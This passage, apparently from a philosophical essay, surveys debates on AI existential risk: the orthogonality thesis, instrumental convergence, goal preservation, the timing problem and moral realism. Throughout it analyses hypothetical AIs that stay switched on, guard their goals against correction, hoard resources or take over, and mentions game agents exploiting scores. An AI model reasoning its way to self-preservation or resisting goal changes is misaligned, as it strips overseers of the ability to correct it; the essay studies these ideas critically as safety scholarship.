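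Other researchers mostly use "general" to mean breadth of ability. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, define general intelligence as "the ability to solve arbitrary solvable problems" and contrast it with the narrow intelligence of self-driving cars and Go engines. Their definition doesn't require the solver to consider which problems are worth solving. Müller and Cannon illustrate *instrumental* intelligence with a definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that also describes breadth, in which intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) observes that this definition implicitly treats intelligence as separable from goals, and contrasts it with an approach that avoids the separation by treating a system's purpose as what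 the system does.

Once the two differences are apart, the cases in the dispute look like this:

| Agent | Range of problems | Evaluates its final goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess program | Narrow | No |
| Omohundro's chess computer | Broad | Not as he describes it |
| A thoughtful adult | Broad | Sometimes |

The risk argument requires agents like the one in the middle row. Müller and Cannon give good reasons to think that an agent in the top row would not take over the world. They also hold that anything broader belongs in the bottom row, which is a substantive claim about minds, although the labels "instrumental" and "general" make it look like a matter of definition.

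Readers on LessWrong offered AIXI as proof that the middle row isn't empty. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about an unknown environment and maximises a given reward. It is about as general as an agent could be, and Müller and Cannon agree that it has no way to revise its reward function. The reply in the thread was that AIXI doesn't reason about its goals at all, so it can't show that an agent could reason about its goals and still keep them.

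This is a fair answer to the first horn, but it concedes a lot on the second, because it accepts that an agent can be extremely general without reflecting on its goals. AIXI is still an awkward example for the defenders. Nobody could build it, since it would need infinite computing power. Its mathematics also assumes that it will go on being AIXI, so it is poorly suited to reason that it can't win if it is turned off.

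### Does reflecting on means include revising ends?

An agent that discovers convergent instrumental goals needs at least two abilities that a chess program lacks. It has to notice facts outside its task that affect whether it succeeds, such as the plug in the wall. To see the point of goal preservation, it also has to recognise that it has a goal that somebody might change. Neither ability requires it to judge the goal by some other standard. When the coffee robot realises that it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, it has a reason to stay on because it has the goal of fetching coffee. It would need another standard to conclude that coffee isn't worth fetching.

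In nearly all of Müller and Cannon's examples of stepping outside a frame, someone changes an instrumental goal in light of a goal they already had, which is what instrumental intelligence is for. The general gives up a battle for the sake of the war, which she still wants to win. To revise her ends, she would have to ask whether her side ought to win. The adult who lets a six-year-old win at chess presumably never cared about beating the child for its own sake.

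The adult who stops playing to do her duty is a better example for them, since she may care about duty for its own sake. Yet she too appears to be weighing one existing concern against another. When a LessWrong reader objected that the paper had shown people changing only their intermediate goals, VCM conceded that "we have no theory of goals here". He allowed that goals might form a hierarchy, and that some might have to stay fixed for an agent to judge anything at all. This is a large concession, because the paper needs some such theory to infer that an agent that can see past the chessboard can also question its final goals.

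Reasoning about means can sometimes lead an agent to change its ends. *why assume agis will optimize for fixed goals*, a LessWrong discussion, imagines a woman called Alice who turns into a werewolf with very different goals at every full moon. Human Alice might chain up the werewolf or look for a cure. The two might also agree to become a single agent that pursues a compromise between their goals, to avoid undoing each other's work. Alice would then have reasoned her way to different final goals. But each side would accept the change because it served that side's present goals better, as in the cases that Miller and colleagues describe, and not because it had found a third goal worthier than both.

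So reflecting on means can include the ability to revise ends, in the sense that changing a goal can itself be a means. It doesn't include the ability to judge final goals by a standard independent of them. Müller and Cannon's argument requires that second ability, but an agent that sees it must survive has given evidence only of the first.

They could make a stronger case by looking at what happens to a goal when the frame widens. As long as AlphaGo+++ considers only the board, "winning" has a clear meaning. Once it can rob banks, it has to decide whether a game counts as won if the opponent took a bribe, or if no opponent is left alive. The rules of Go don't cover these cases, so the system has to make its final goal more definite. That is a way of deliberating about ends, and an agent can't avoid it by being good at means. It then seems more plausible that the system could think a win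 by superior play is more honourable than one by bribery, since that thought could be part of working out what a win is.

If many real goals are vague in this way, the picture of a fixed goal with a planner attached is too simple. Müller and Cannon suggest something similar when they say there may be a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence, through intelligence that can widen its frame somewhat, to unlimited consideration of goals.

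If an AI has to interpret its goals, that would complicate the orthogonality thesis more than it would refute it. A system told to win could take "winning" to mean winning fairly, or it could take it to mean getting the scorer to record a win by any means. Having to interpret the goal doesn't make the fair reading more likely. It would also make the AI's eventual goals harder to infer from its instructions, which is a reason for concern.

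### Being able to reflect and doing it

Even if any AI clever enough to be dangerous could also evaluate its final goals by an independent standard, it might not do so. Dung thinks a superintelligence would probably be able to reconsider its goals but might have no motive to. Häggström leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goals, and suspects that this may depend on how its builders design it.

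Müller and Cannon's appeal to humans doesn't close this gap. Some people reflect on their goals more than others, and some who reflect a great deal keep the goals they started with. Two fervent nationalists from rival countries could both become much cleverer and better informed without changing sides, because neither chose a side by reasoning. Häggström goes further and suggests that we may try out one purpose in life after another because we can't see clearly what our final goals are, if we have any. An AI that knew exactly what its final goals were would not have this reason to try out others.

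That account explains away the human evidence neatly, but it assumes that a superintelligence would have definite final goals and know what they are. A very capable system could be as unsure of what it wants as we are. It would then have more reason to reflect on its goals, though where that reflection would lead is a separate question. Asked about this on LessWrong, VCM replied that "one might say we assume" the results of reflecting on goals are not random. He also called it a crucial issue whether they would resemble the results of human reflection on morality. An AI could reach conclusions that are far from random and still leave no place for humans.

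It also matters when the reflection happens. An AI might wipe out humanity and realize only a thousand years later that its devotion to Go was misguided. That would show that its goal wasn't stable, but the change would come too late to prevent the extinction.

### Stating the argument without the word

When an argument turns on an ambiguous word, a good test is to drop the word and see what is left. The two premises can be put in terms of abilities:

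1. People may well build an AI agent with abilities that would put it out of human control.
2. Those abilities do not rule out dangerous final goals.

These premises don't rely on two meanings of "intelligence". They need a further claim about how likely dangerous goals are to establish a risk worth worrying about, but the short argument also lacked that claim. Müller and Cannon could reject the second premise by claiming that the abilities in question bring with them a tendency to drop dangerous goals, but they would then be disputing a premise rather than charging the argument with equivocation.

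The abilities needn't amount to superintelligence either. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity if it were superior in some strategically important domains, presumably ones such as hacking, persuasion or weapons design. It would have to think well beyond its immediate task, but it could still be worse than us at other things, including moral philosophy.

VCM stated Müller and Cannon's position in terms of degree. An AI needs a fairly high degree of generality to pose an existential risk, he wrote, but "that high degree would then exclude orthogonality". This amounts to a claim about the order of two thresholds. As an AI becomes more general, it becomes dangerous at some point, and there may be a point at which it could no longer keep an arbitrary goal. The dilemma works only if the AI reaches the second point no later than the first. Müller and Cannon give no argument for that order,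 and if breadth and reflection are separate abilities, the second point may not exist.

The paper's singularity claim is that superintelligent AI *would* be out of human control, and VCM confirmed that "would" meant definitely. Readers objected that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be. VCM also conceded that the stronger claim might not be necessary, and said that the argument has a different shape without it. That makes the paper's case harder, because a critic of an argument about probabilities has to show that nearly all dangerous intelligent agents would question their goals, not just that some intelligent agents would.

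VCM wrote that they don't deny that AI poses an existential risk, and that they had tried to strengthen the standard argument and failed. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. Someone worried about AI agents that pursue the wrong goals very effectively could accept much of the paper and still be worried.

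Dung says that to refute the orthogonality thesis, critics would have to show that an agent can't have or learn certain problem-solving abilities unless it has particular final goals. Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't show this, but at least one recent critic has tried to show something like it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. It argues that the two developed together in living things, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden".

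This may be a good account of how animals come to be intelligent. It suggests that a mind needs *some* values to direct its learning, but leaves open which ones. Foxes and hares have both evolved to learn what they need, yet their needs are sharply opposed. An AI whose intelligence involved values could be dangerous to us, as a fox is to hares.

Dung finds some evidence for separation in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers can choose almost any reward function and train a system to become excellent at maximising it, within limits (rewards mustn't be too rare, for example). Some systems trained on video games found ways to pile up points without playing as the designers intended, for instance by going round in circles indefinitely. Arguably, they left the intended frame without questioning the score. But these are narrow systems that found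 their tricks through training, so they are weak evidence about an agent that could think about its score and ask whether it was worth having.

Dung leaves open whether training on a similarly wide variety of rewards could produce an AI able to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If it couldn't, there would be some limits on the goals a highly capable AI could have. That would help Müller and Cannon only if the limits excluded the dangerous goals. An AI trained with a reward that taught it to plan well in many environments might end up caring about people, or about whatever its planning had been rewarded for achieving.

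## Would a highly intelligent agent give up its final goals?

Most defenders of the risk argument expect a highly intelligent agent to keep its final goals, even if it can think of worthier ones. An agent considering a change of goal has to judge the change by some standard, and they argue that it will use its current goal.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström imagines a paperclip maximiser that starts to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a way to compare the two goals. It still has the goal of maximising paperclips, so it asks which goal would lead to more of them. In most situations the answer is the paperclip goal, so the AI keeps it. This is the standard argument that goal preservation is a convergent instrumental goal.

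The argument depends on how an agent scores the future. Suppose an AI's only final goal is to have 500 new trees on a hillside by Friday evening. It can plant 100 a day, starting on Monday, and there is a 20% chance that bad weather will make it fall short. On Monday evening it could press a button that replaces this goal with a different one, that the hillside's gate be shut on Friday. The gate is shut already and nobody is going to open it. A score of 1 means certain success:

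| How the AI scores its options | Keep the goal | Press the button | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday's result, by the goal it has on Monday | 0.8 | 0 | Keep |
| Friday's result, by the goal it has on Friday | 0.8 | 1 | Press |
| Monday's work only, by the goal it has on Monday | 100 trees | 100 trees | Neither |

Häggström's paperclip maximiser would keep its goal because it judges the future by the goal it has now. An agent that judged the future by whatever goal it would have then would have reason to give itself goals that were trivially easy to achieve. An agent that cared only about the present would have no preference between keeping its goal and changing it.

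When people care deeply about something, they often judge the future by the goals they have now. A father who wants his children to be safe would refuse a drug that made him indifferent to them, no matter how content it made him.

### Four explanations for keeping a bad goal

Müller and Cannon consider four reasons why a superintelligence might go on pursuing a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the new ones. They think all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

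Häggström agrees that a superintelligence would be *able* to reflect, because by definition it surpasses people in virtually every domain. He also dismisses the idea of an AI that revises its goals without acting on the new ones. In AI theory, a system's goal is whatever it acts towards, so an AI that claimed to have adopted the goal of protecting ecosystems but kept making paperclips would still have the paperclip goal. That definition is sensible, but it allows for an AI that *believes* ecosystems matter more than paperclips and doesn't act on the belief, a possibility that becomes important when the subject is morality.

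He thinks a superintelligence would reflect on its instrumental goals constantly, since choosing them well is a hallmark of intelligence. He is less sure whether it would reflect on its final goals. Humans seem to step back and examine their lives more than other animals do, and "extrapolating wildly" from this, he suggests that a superintelligence might do it even more often.

His real disagreement with Müller and Cannon is about whether an AI would revise its final goal. He expects an AI that reflects on its final goal to judge it by the standard it already has and, outside special situations, to keep it. Human behavior is some evidence against this, because people do seem to change which things they want for their own sake.

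Dung offers two replies to this evidence. First, final goals in humans may be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises by thinking about them. Second, in many current AI systems, training fixes the final goals independently of the system's reasoning, which may not be true of people.

The comparison with drives helps Dung only if a superintelligence's motives are much simpler than ours. A hunger striker still wants food, but refuses it for the sake of something she cares about more, so her drive survives reflection without controlling what she does. An AI with a single drive would have no other motive to weigh against it. Häggström's example of human single-mindedness, a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin, has the same weakness, because many addicts care about other things too and would gladly lose the craving.

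### Was it ever the agent's goal?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't look beyond its narrow view, see that preserving ecosystems is better by some more fundamental measure of value, and switch to that goal.

Häggström answered that an AI that switched from making paperclips to a worthier goal would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been something like "make as many paperclips as possible until you find a worthier goal, and then pursue that instead". It would still be following that original goal when it switched.

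Some apparent changes of final goal are only changes in how an agent pursues a deeper goal. A student who says he wants to be a doctor, and drops the idea when he learns what doctors earn, probably wanted money all along. But if we can always explain a change this way, concluding whenever an AI changes course that we had misidentified its goal, then "intelligent agents keep their final goals" becomes true by definition and we can't use it to predict what any agent will do. To make a prediction, we would need evidence about the goal other than whether the agent keeps it, such as evidence about how the system works inside.

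Häggström concedes that his answer "has a bit of circularity to it". It assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of maximising paperclips, which is part of the theory he is defending.

If more or less any final goal is possible, as the orthogonality thesis holds, then an AI could have a goal that includes a condition for abandoning it, such as "make paperclips until you find something worthier". A superintelligence with that goal would be open to improvement in the way Lindenfors had in mind, if its measure of worthiness was good. The thesis gives no reason to expect an AI without such a condition rather than one with it.

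### An offer of 10¹⁷ paperclips

An agent that judges by its present goal may also give that goal up. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems kidnaps the paperclip maximiser. The kidnapper can read the source code and see what the captive's final goal is. It orders the captive to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the captive refuses, the kidnapper will destroy it and every paperclip it comes across. If the captive obeys, the kidnapper will build a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, and have it maintained.

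The captive rewrites its goal because it calculates that doing so will lead to more paperclips. The case resembles that of the villain with the brain scanner in Miller and colleagues' paper, but here many people would call the new goal an improvement. That is a coincidence, because the captive never considers whether ecosystems matter. If the kidnapper had wanted to boil the oceans, the same calculation would have led the captive to adopt that goal.

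Häggström notes that the result depends on how the captive makes decisions. It gives in if it follows causal decision theory, which recommends the action with the best expected effects, or evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. But it seems to hold out if it follows functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach under which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. The theory was developed partly to protect agents from this sort of pressure.

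The defenders hold that even in the exceptional cases, an agent changes its goal only because the change serves the old goal. Three philosophers object that an agent would make no instrumental mistake if it simply abandoned its goal.

### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends on the basis of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the difference with a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. Pressing the button is an effective means to his end, but on a value-based theory, which holds that the ends we ought to pursue depend on what is independently valuable,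 he ought to have had a different end.

The instrumental convergence thesis is about means-rationality. Its proponents want it to apply to agents with almost any goals, including terrible ones, so they can't assume that a superintelligence chooses its ends well. According to Southan, Ward and Semler, an agent that abandons its goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because abandoning the goal isn't a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

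Suppose the tree-planting AI does press the button:

- Monday, daytime: It wants 500 trees on the hillside by Friday and plants the first 100.
- Monday, 8 p.m.: It presses the button. It now wants only that the gate be shut.
- Tuesday to Thursday: It plants nothing. The gate stays shut.
- Friday evening: The hillside has 100 new trees, 400 short of the old target.

During the day on Monday, the AI wanted the trees and did what it could to get them. From Tuesday it neglected them, but it no longer wanted them, and means-rationality doesn't require anyone to pursue other people's goals or goals they used to have. By Friday the tree-planting goal had failed, but the AI had not failed at any goal it then had. The timing problem is that there seems to be no moment when the AI chose bad means.

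The obvious objection is that the moment was just before 8 p.m. on Monday, when the AI still wanted the trees and knew that pressing the button would leave the hillside mostly bare. Continuing to want the trees was a necessary means to getting them planted, and the AI gave it up.

Southan, Ward and Semler call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of the means you will need to achieve your goal later. If the AI had thrown its only spade into a river on Monday evening and still wanted the trees, it would have acted irrationally, because it would have had no way to achieve its goal on Tuesday. But they think a goal is a special kind of means, because once the AI has dropped the goal, it will never want the trees while being unable to plant them.

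A common way of stating the requirements of means-rationality lends them some support. On this "wide-scope" view, rationality forbids certain combinations of attitudes, such as intending to run a marathon while believing that you can't do it without training and having no intention of training. You can meet this requirement equally well by starting to train or by giving up the goal of running the marathon.

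### Wanting something after you stop wanting it

Southan, Ward and Semler's reply to the delay objection seems to prove too much. Suppose a man knows that an operation next week will end his interest in his orchard. Today he wants the trees to survive the summer for their own sake, and they will survive only if he asks his neighbour to water them. If he doesn't ask, the trees will die after he has stopped caring, so he will never fail at a goal he still has. Yet not asking is surely a bad choice by the standard of what he wants today.

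They could answer that their exemption covers only goals, and asking a neighbour for help isn't a goal. But they defend the exemption on the grounds that the agent will no longer have the goal when it fails, and the same is true of the man with the orchard. If that doesn't excuse him, it is hard to see why it should excuse the AI. Critics of the timing problem conclude more generally that an agent is means-irrational when it knowingly fails to do what its goal requires, whether or not it still exists or still cares about the goal when the outcome occurs.

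The objection is strongest for goals that don't depend on the agent's continuing to have them. The timing argument is convincing for someone who fancies an ice cream this evening, because she wants it on the assumption that she will still fancy it then. If she could lose the craving by taking a walk, doing so wouldn't work against her goal. The argument is much less convincing for the father who wants his children to be safe, because he wants them safe whether or not he goes on caring.

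An AI could have either kind of final goal. Omohundro's chess robot might want to win chess games whether or not winning remains its goal, or only for as long as it does. The robot has a clear reason to protect the goal from change only in the first case. So the timing problem may reduce the range of agents that have reason to preserve their goals without removing goal preservation from the list of convergent instrumental goals.

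Other critics reply that an AI can plan over time. If it uses its present goal to choose a plan for the whole week, it will compare 500 trees with 100 and leave the button alone. It needs to look only a little way ahead, since changing its goal tonight would usually lead to worse choices tomorrow. On this view, the timing problem affects only very short-sighted agents, which would probably not be capable enough to be dangerous.

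Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can drop its goal without being irrational, and they don't think short-sightedness is the issue. They grant that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an agent can be perfectly rational in keeping its goal for that reason. An AI built to judge every plan by the goal it started with would certainly keep that goal, but they could say that it does so because of how it was built, and that means-rationality alone doesn't require agents to be built that way.

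The problem with this answer is that it changes the question. Southan, posting as Rhyss on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced the paper as arguing that instrumental rationality "doesn't require" goal preservation. The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that it is false that a rational agent "will tend to preserve its goals" because doing so makes it better at achieving them. Showing that rationality permits agents to drop their goals isn't enough to establish the stronger claim. Rationality may permit a hungry person with a sandwich to stop wanting lunch, but we would still expect that person to eat the sandwich.

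A person who gives up on a marathon usually has a motive, such as wanting her evenings back. The tree-planting AI has no other final goal, so it has nothing to gain from pressing the button by any standard it accepts on Monday. If it did press the button, we would need something else to explain why, such as a glitch, a random urge or a redesign by its makers. This lack of a motive matters more for predicting what agents will do than whether pressing the button counts as irrational.

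Defenders can also give reasons to expect stable goals that don't depend on the convergence thesis. Humans often try to protect what they value, and builders may want AI systems that pursue long projects without losing interest. But these reasons apply only to some kinds of AI, and Omohundro and Bostrom wanted their claims to cover advanced AI in general, including systems quite unlike us. A person who stops caring about friendship may end up worse off, but such a system might have no well-being, and so no self-interested reason to keep its goals.

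### If intelligence doesn't hold goals in place

If the timing problem succeeded after all, Häggström's defence against Müller and Cannon would be somewhat weaker. He could no longer say that an AI makes an instrumental mistake if it reflects on its paperclip goal and drops it, or that higher instrumental intelligence will reliably prevent such changes. He would have to rely on features of particular AI designs instead.

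The timing problem would help Müller and Cannon much less than it appears to. They need reflection to improve a superintelligence's goals, or at least to remove the most dangerous ones. The timing problem only removes an objection to changing goals, whether for better or worse. If means-rationality permits a paperclip maximiser to become a conservationist, it also permits the reverse, so builders who had given an AI good goals could no longer count on its intelligence to preserve them.

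Müller and Cannon need something that would lead intelligent agents to adopt better goals, not just different ones. The most direct candidate is moral truth.

### What moral truth would have to do

If moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence might discover those facts and change its goals to fit. Häggström takes this possibility seriously but is sceptical. He points out that it also requires that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn these facts and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls the combination of moral realism and these two further conditions the Moral Realism Tall Order.

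The argument that a highly intelligent AI would give up its final goals for moral reasons needs all three assumptions. If there are no moral truths, the AI has none to discover. If there are some but intelligence isn't enough to find them, a highly intelligent AI may never learn that it is doing wrong. And if it can find them without being moved by them, it may keep its goals anyway, as in the Go player example.

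If the Tall Order is true, most of Häggström's case for goal preservation fails. The paperclip maximiser would abandon its goal unless, improbably, turning the world into paperclips were morally right. His answer to Lindenfors would also fail, since an intelligent agent could not have a stable final goal of that kind. Häggström remarks on how benign such a universe would be, since its laws would allow matter to form intelligent minds and guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent mind would work for the good.

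Philosophers disagree about the components. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is and whether it can be true) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% favoured moral internalism, the view that judging that you ought to do something is necessarily linked to having a reason or motive to do it, and about 45% favoured externalism, which denies that link. If the two questions were unrelated, roughly 27% would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Even those who hold both views might not accept a form of internalism strong enough for the Tall Order.

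### The professor who doesn't care

Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. Dung notes that a superintelligence might not meet that condition. Many internalists also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one, so an AI might have some motivation to spare humanity but a much stronger motivation to make paperclips.

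Dung then grants, for the sake of argument, the strongest version, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something is always motivated to do it. It seems to follow that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would be motivated to act morally.

He argues that this misunderstands internalism. An amoralist understands moral theory very well but doesn't care about it. She might be a professor of moral philosophy who writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong, yet feels no motivation to avoid cruelty herself. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she makes genuine moral judgements. On some accounts she uses "wrong" in an inverted-commas sense, to mean roughly what other people call wrong, and on others she hasn't fully grasped the concept.

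A superintelligence could be like this professor. It could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and strong internalism would imply only that its statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement. Strong internalism sets a condition for what counts as a sincere moral judgement, but it doesn't give any agent the motivation to meet that condition.

This reply exposes a tension in the Tall Order. The more motivation a genuine moral judgement requires by definition, the harder it is to show that intelligence is enough to make one. A superintelligence would probably have moral knowledge if that only means getting the answers right, but it might not care. If moral knowledge also includes caring, we can't assume that a superintelligence would have it just because it is good at getting answers right.

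The most promising reply is that failing to care is a failure of reason. Müller and Cannon attribute a view of this kind to Kant, who held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. On that view, the uncaring professor is less rational than she seems. A Kantian would reject Dung's assumption that whatever she lacks is independent of her intelligence. But the Kantian would then have to show that an agent can't be extremely good at prediction and planning without this further kind of rationality. Prediction and planning are the abilities that make a superintelligence dangerous, and they are all that Bostrom means by "intelligence".

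### Learning values along with everything else

A more empirical argument is that minds acquire moral and intellectual abilities together. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported Nazi Germany. There were exceptions, and Dung considers Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking. This is weak evidence about AI. The scientists had human upbringings and emotions like everyone else, and many had good reasons of their own to oppose the regime, so we can't tell how much their intelligence contributed.

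The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more careful case, which Dung discusses. Drawing partly on evidence of cognitive deficits in psychopaths, Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If so, a system with high general intelligence might have built-in moral sensitivity that would be hard to remove without damaging its other abilities. His suggestion is compatible with the orthogonality thesis because it allows for immoral superintelligences, but they would be unusual, which would make the risk argument much weaker.

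Dung replies with his distinction between moral reasoning and final goals. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that knowledge alone will change the AI's final goals, but it is less effective against Railton, who is concerned with how a system gets its goals. If a system acquires its values while it is learning to understand the world, we can't assume that making paperclips will be its only goal when it becomes superintelligent.

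Francis Heylighen extends this argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, absorb human values along with human knowledge because they learn from text that people have written, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. An intelligence without values would have to evaluate far more possibilities than any physical computer could handle, which is an extreme form of the frame problem. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, and that the frame problem also rules out the scenario in which AI systems converge on dangerous instrumental goals.

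Heylighen gives a plausible reason to think that a useful AI needs a rich sense of what matters to people, but a con artist also needs one, to know what his victims will trust and overlook. Human text contains people's cruelty and ambition as well as their kindness, so a system that learned from it could pick up any of these. And an agent doesn't need to compute a complete utility function to notice that it will achieve more if nobody turns it off.

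### Two repairs and their costs

Müller and Cannon consider two added assumptions that could defend the risk argument against their objection, and they find that both have serious drawbacks.

One possible assumption is relativism. If any goal is as good as any other, reflection can't lead an agent to a better one, so orthogonality would hold even for general intelligence. But Müller and Cannon think that relativists could call extinction a "risk" only in their own ethics, that it may be a good outcome in somebody else's, and that there is no way to discuss which ethics is better. They add that nobody who makes the risk argument has stated or defended this assumption.

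Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is highly sceptical of moral realism but says he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks realists often add little more than table-thumping when they insist it is *true* that you mustn't stomp on babies. Blackburn isn't a realist in their sense, but he says he is as certain as they are that stomping on babies is wrong. People can argue about ethics by appealing to facts, to consistency and to concerns they share, without assuming that their conclusions would bind every possible mind.

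The risk argument depends on an even weaker claim, that a goal can be bad without its badness motivating an AI to give it up. The argument doesn't require all goals to be equally good.

That claim is close to the other repair, that an AI might see what is right but lack the motivation to do it. Hume's theory of motivation would support this, though Müller and Cannon quote Bostrom as saying that the orthogonality thesis does not presuppose Hume's theory.

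Müller and Cannon respond to the repair by asking whether moral insight without moral motivation is possible, whether a superintelligent AI could have no motivation, and whether such an AI would be an existential risk. Only the first question matters here, because the paperclip maximiser lacks *moral* motivation but is extremely motivated to make paperclips.

They also say that anyone who adopts this repair no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They have a point, because the risk argument requires only that some dangerous goals survive a superintelligent agent's moral insight. A critic who accepts that some could survive can no longer argue that reflection would make a superintelligence safe.

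### When morality isn't on our side

Even a superintelligence that discovered the moral truth and acted on it might not be safe for us. Häggström describes a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that we ought to maximise pleasure minus suffering. The AI would then have strong moral reasons to convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from optimal by that measure, so the AI would turn our matter into hedonium too.

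Bostrom suggests that if we could choose the AI's goals, we could compromise by letting it turn nearly all of the accessible universe into hedonium while keeping a small reserve, such as the Milky Way, for humans and other animals. But if the Tall Order were true, we might not have that choice, because the AI would end up with the goals morality prescribed, whatever its builders wanted.

Müller and Cannon accept that morality might favour human extinction, but think that calling extinction a "risk" would then go against the spirit of the word. Dung similarly says that we probably ought not to resist a morally adequate AI if our extinction really were for the best. That answer should be less satisfying to someone who wants to know whether humanity will survive, because it changes how we should judge extinction without making it less likely.

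### Many stable goals, a few or one

Stuart Armstrong suggested, and Häggström adopts, a picture in which every possible final goal is a point on a map and an AI's changing goals trace a path across it. Some paths end at a goal that the AI will keep from then on. The dispute is about how many such goals there are.

If orthogonality holds in Häggström's sense, most goals are stable, meaning that an AI could settle on them permanently. If the Tall Order is true, the only stable goal is the one that morality prescribes, though Häggström allows for several if morality permits different ways of breaking ties. Conceivably, no goal is stable, and the AI's goals keep changing forever. There might also be a limited number of stable goals, with every AI that reflects for long enough ending up with one of them.

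Goal preservation would make most points stable, because an AI that judges every change by its present goal will usually stay where it is. If the timing problem is a sound objection, instrumental reasoning alone doesn't guarantee this stability, and the number of stable goals depends more on how builders design AI systems and what else influences those systems. A threat like the one in the Kebnekaise case could move an AI away from an otherwise stable point.

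If only a few goals were stable, builders would have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis seems to offer, but more than they would have under the Tall Order. They would need to find out which of the stable goals are good for us, then give the AI a starting point that leads to one of them. The orthogonality thesis could then be true only of the goals an AI starts with, since an AI could start with nearly any goal and still end up with one of the few stable ones.

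Häggström doesn't know how many stable goals there are, and he treats the Tall Order as one more uncertainty in an estimate of risk. Let *q* be the probability that the Tall Order is true, *p* the probability of catastrophe if it is false, and *r* the probability of catastrophe if it is true. The overall probability of catastrophe is then *qr* + (1 − *q*)*p*. With made-up values of 30% for *q*, 10% for *p* and 1% for *r*, this is 7.3%. Someone who relied on moral truth alone to bring the total close to zero would have to be nearly certain that realism, knowability and motivation all hold and that the true morality favors our survival.

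## What does it take for an action to promote a goal?

Even if a superintelligence keeps its final goal, the risk argument works only if the superintelligence also has reason to do dangerous things for the sake of that goal. It therefore matters what it takes for an action to serve a goal, or, as philosophers say, to promote it. Promotion is easy to recognise in everyday cases. Putting up an umbrella without holes promotes the goal of staying dry, so people who want to stay dry have a reason to do it. Someone who wants to get wet has no such reason. Sharadin argues that claims about instrumental convergence can't rest on easy cases like this, because whether those claims are true depends on what promotion is.

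### From promotion to reasons

Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's case for dangerous convergence as follows:

1. An agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. (Promotionalism)
2. Almost whatever goals a superintelligent agent has, acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes them.
3. So, almost whatever goals a superintelligent agent has, it has an instrumental reason to act to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

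The argument is valid, and it relies on only half of promotionalism, the claim that if an action promotes a goal, there is an instrumental reason to do it. Promotionalists also hold that instrumental reasons have no other source, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Since nearly all philosophers accept some version of promotionalism, Sharadin grants it and focuses on the claim about resources.

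Sharadin imagines a magic button that immediately achieves one of the presser's goals. Every agent would have a reason to press it, whatever its goals. The claim about resources is, in effect, that having extreme resources is almost like having such a button. This is intuitive, since an agent with more energy than it can use could trade the surplus for something it needs. But Sharadin thinks intuition is too weak a basis for deciding, for example, that nobody should build very capable AI. He has a point, though it would be equally rash to stop worrying about such AI merely because philosophers haven't agreed on a theory of promotion.

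Also, the conclusion is only that the agent has *a* reason, which could be very slight. Sharadin sets aside how strong such reasons are here, but he suspects that, if they exist, they are usually extremely weak.

### Earlier arguments of this kind

Philosophers were looking for reasons that all agents share, whatever their goals, long before anyone worried about superintelligence. Sharadin collects several of these attempts, all with reassuring conclusions.

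On one common reading, Kant argues this way for a duty to help others. People have limited powers, so whatever they want, they will sometimes need help to get it. Everyone therefore has an instrumental reason to want a world where people are disposed to help one another. John Rawls held that any rational and reasonable person would want certain "primary goods", whatever their idea of a good life. He used them to argue that people who had to choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would guarantee certain basic rights and protect the worst off.

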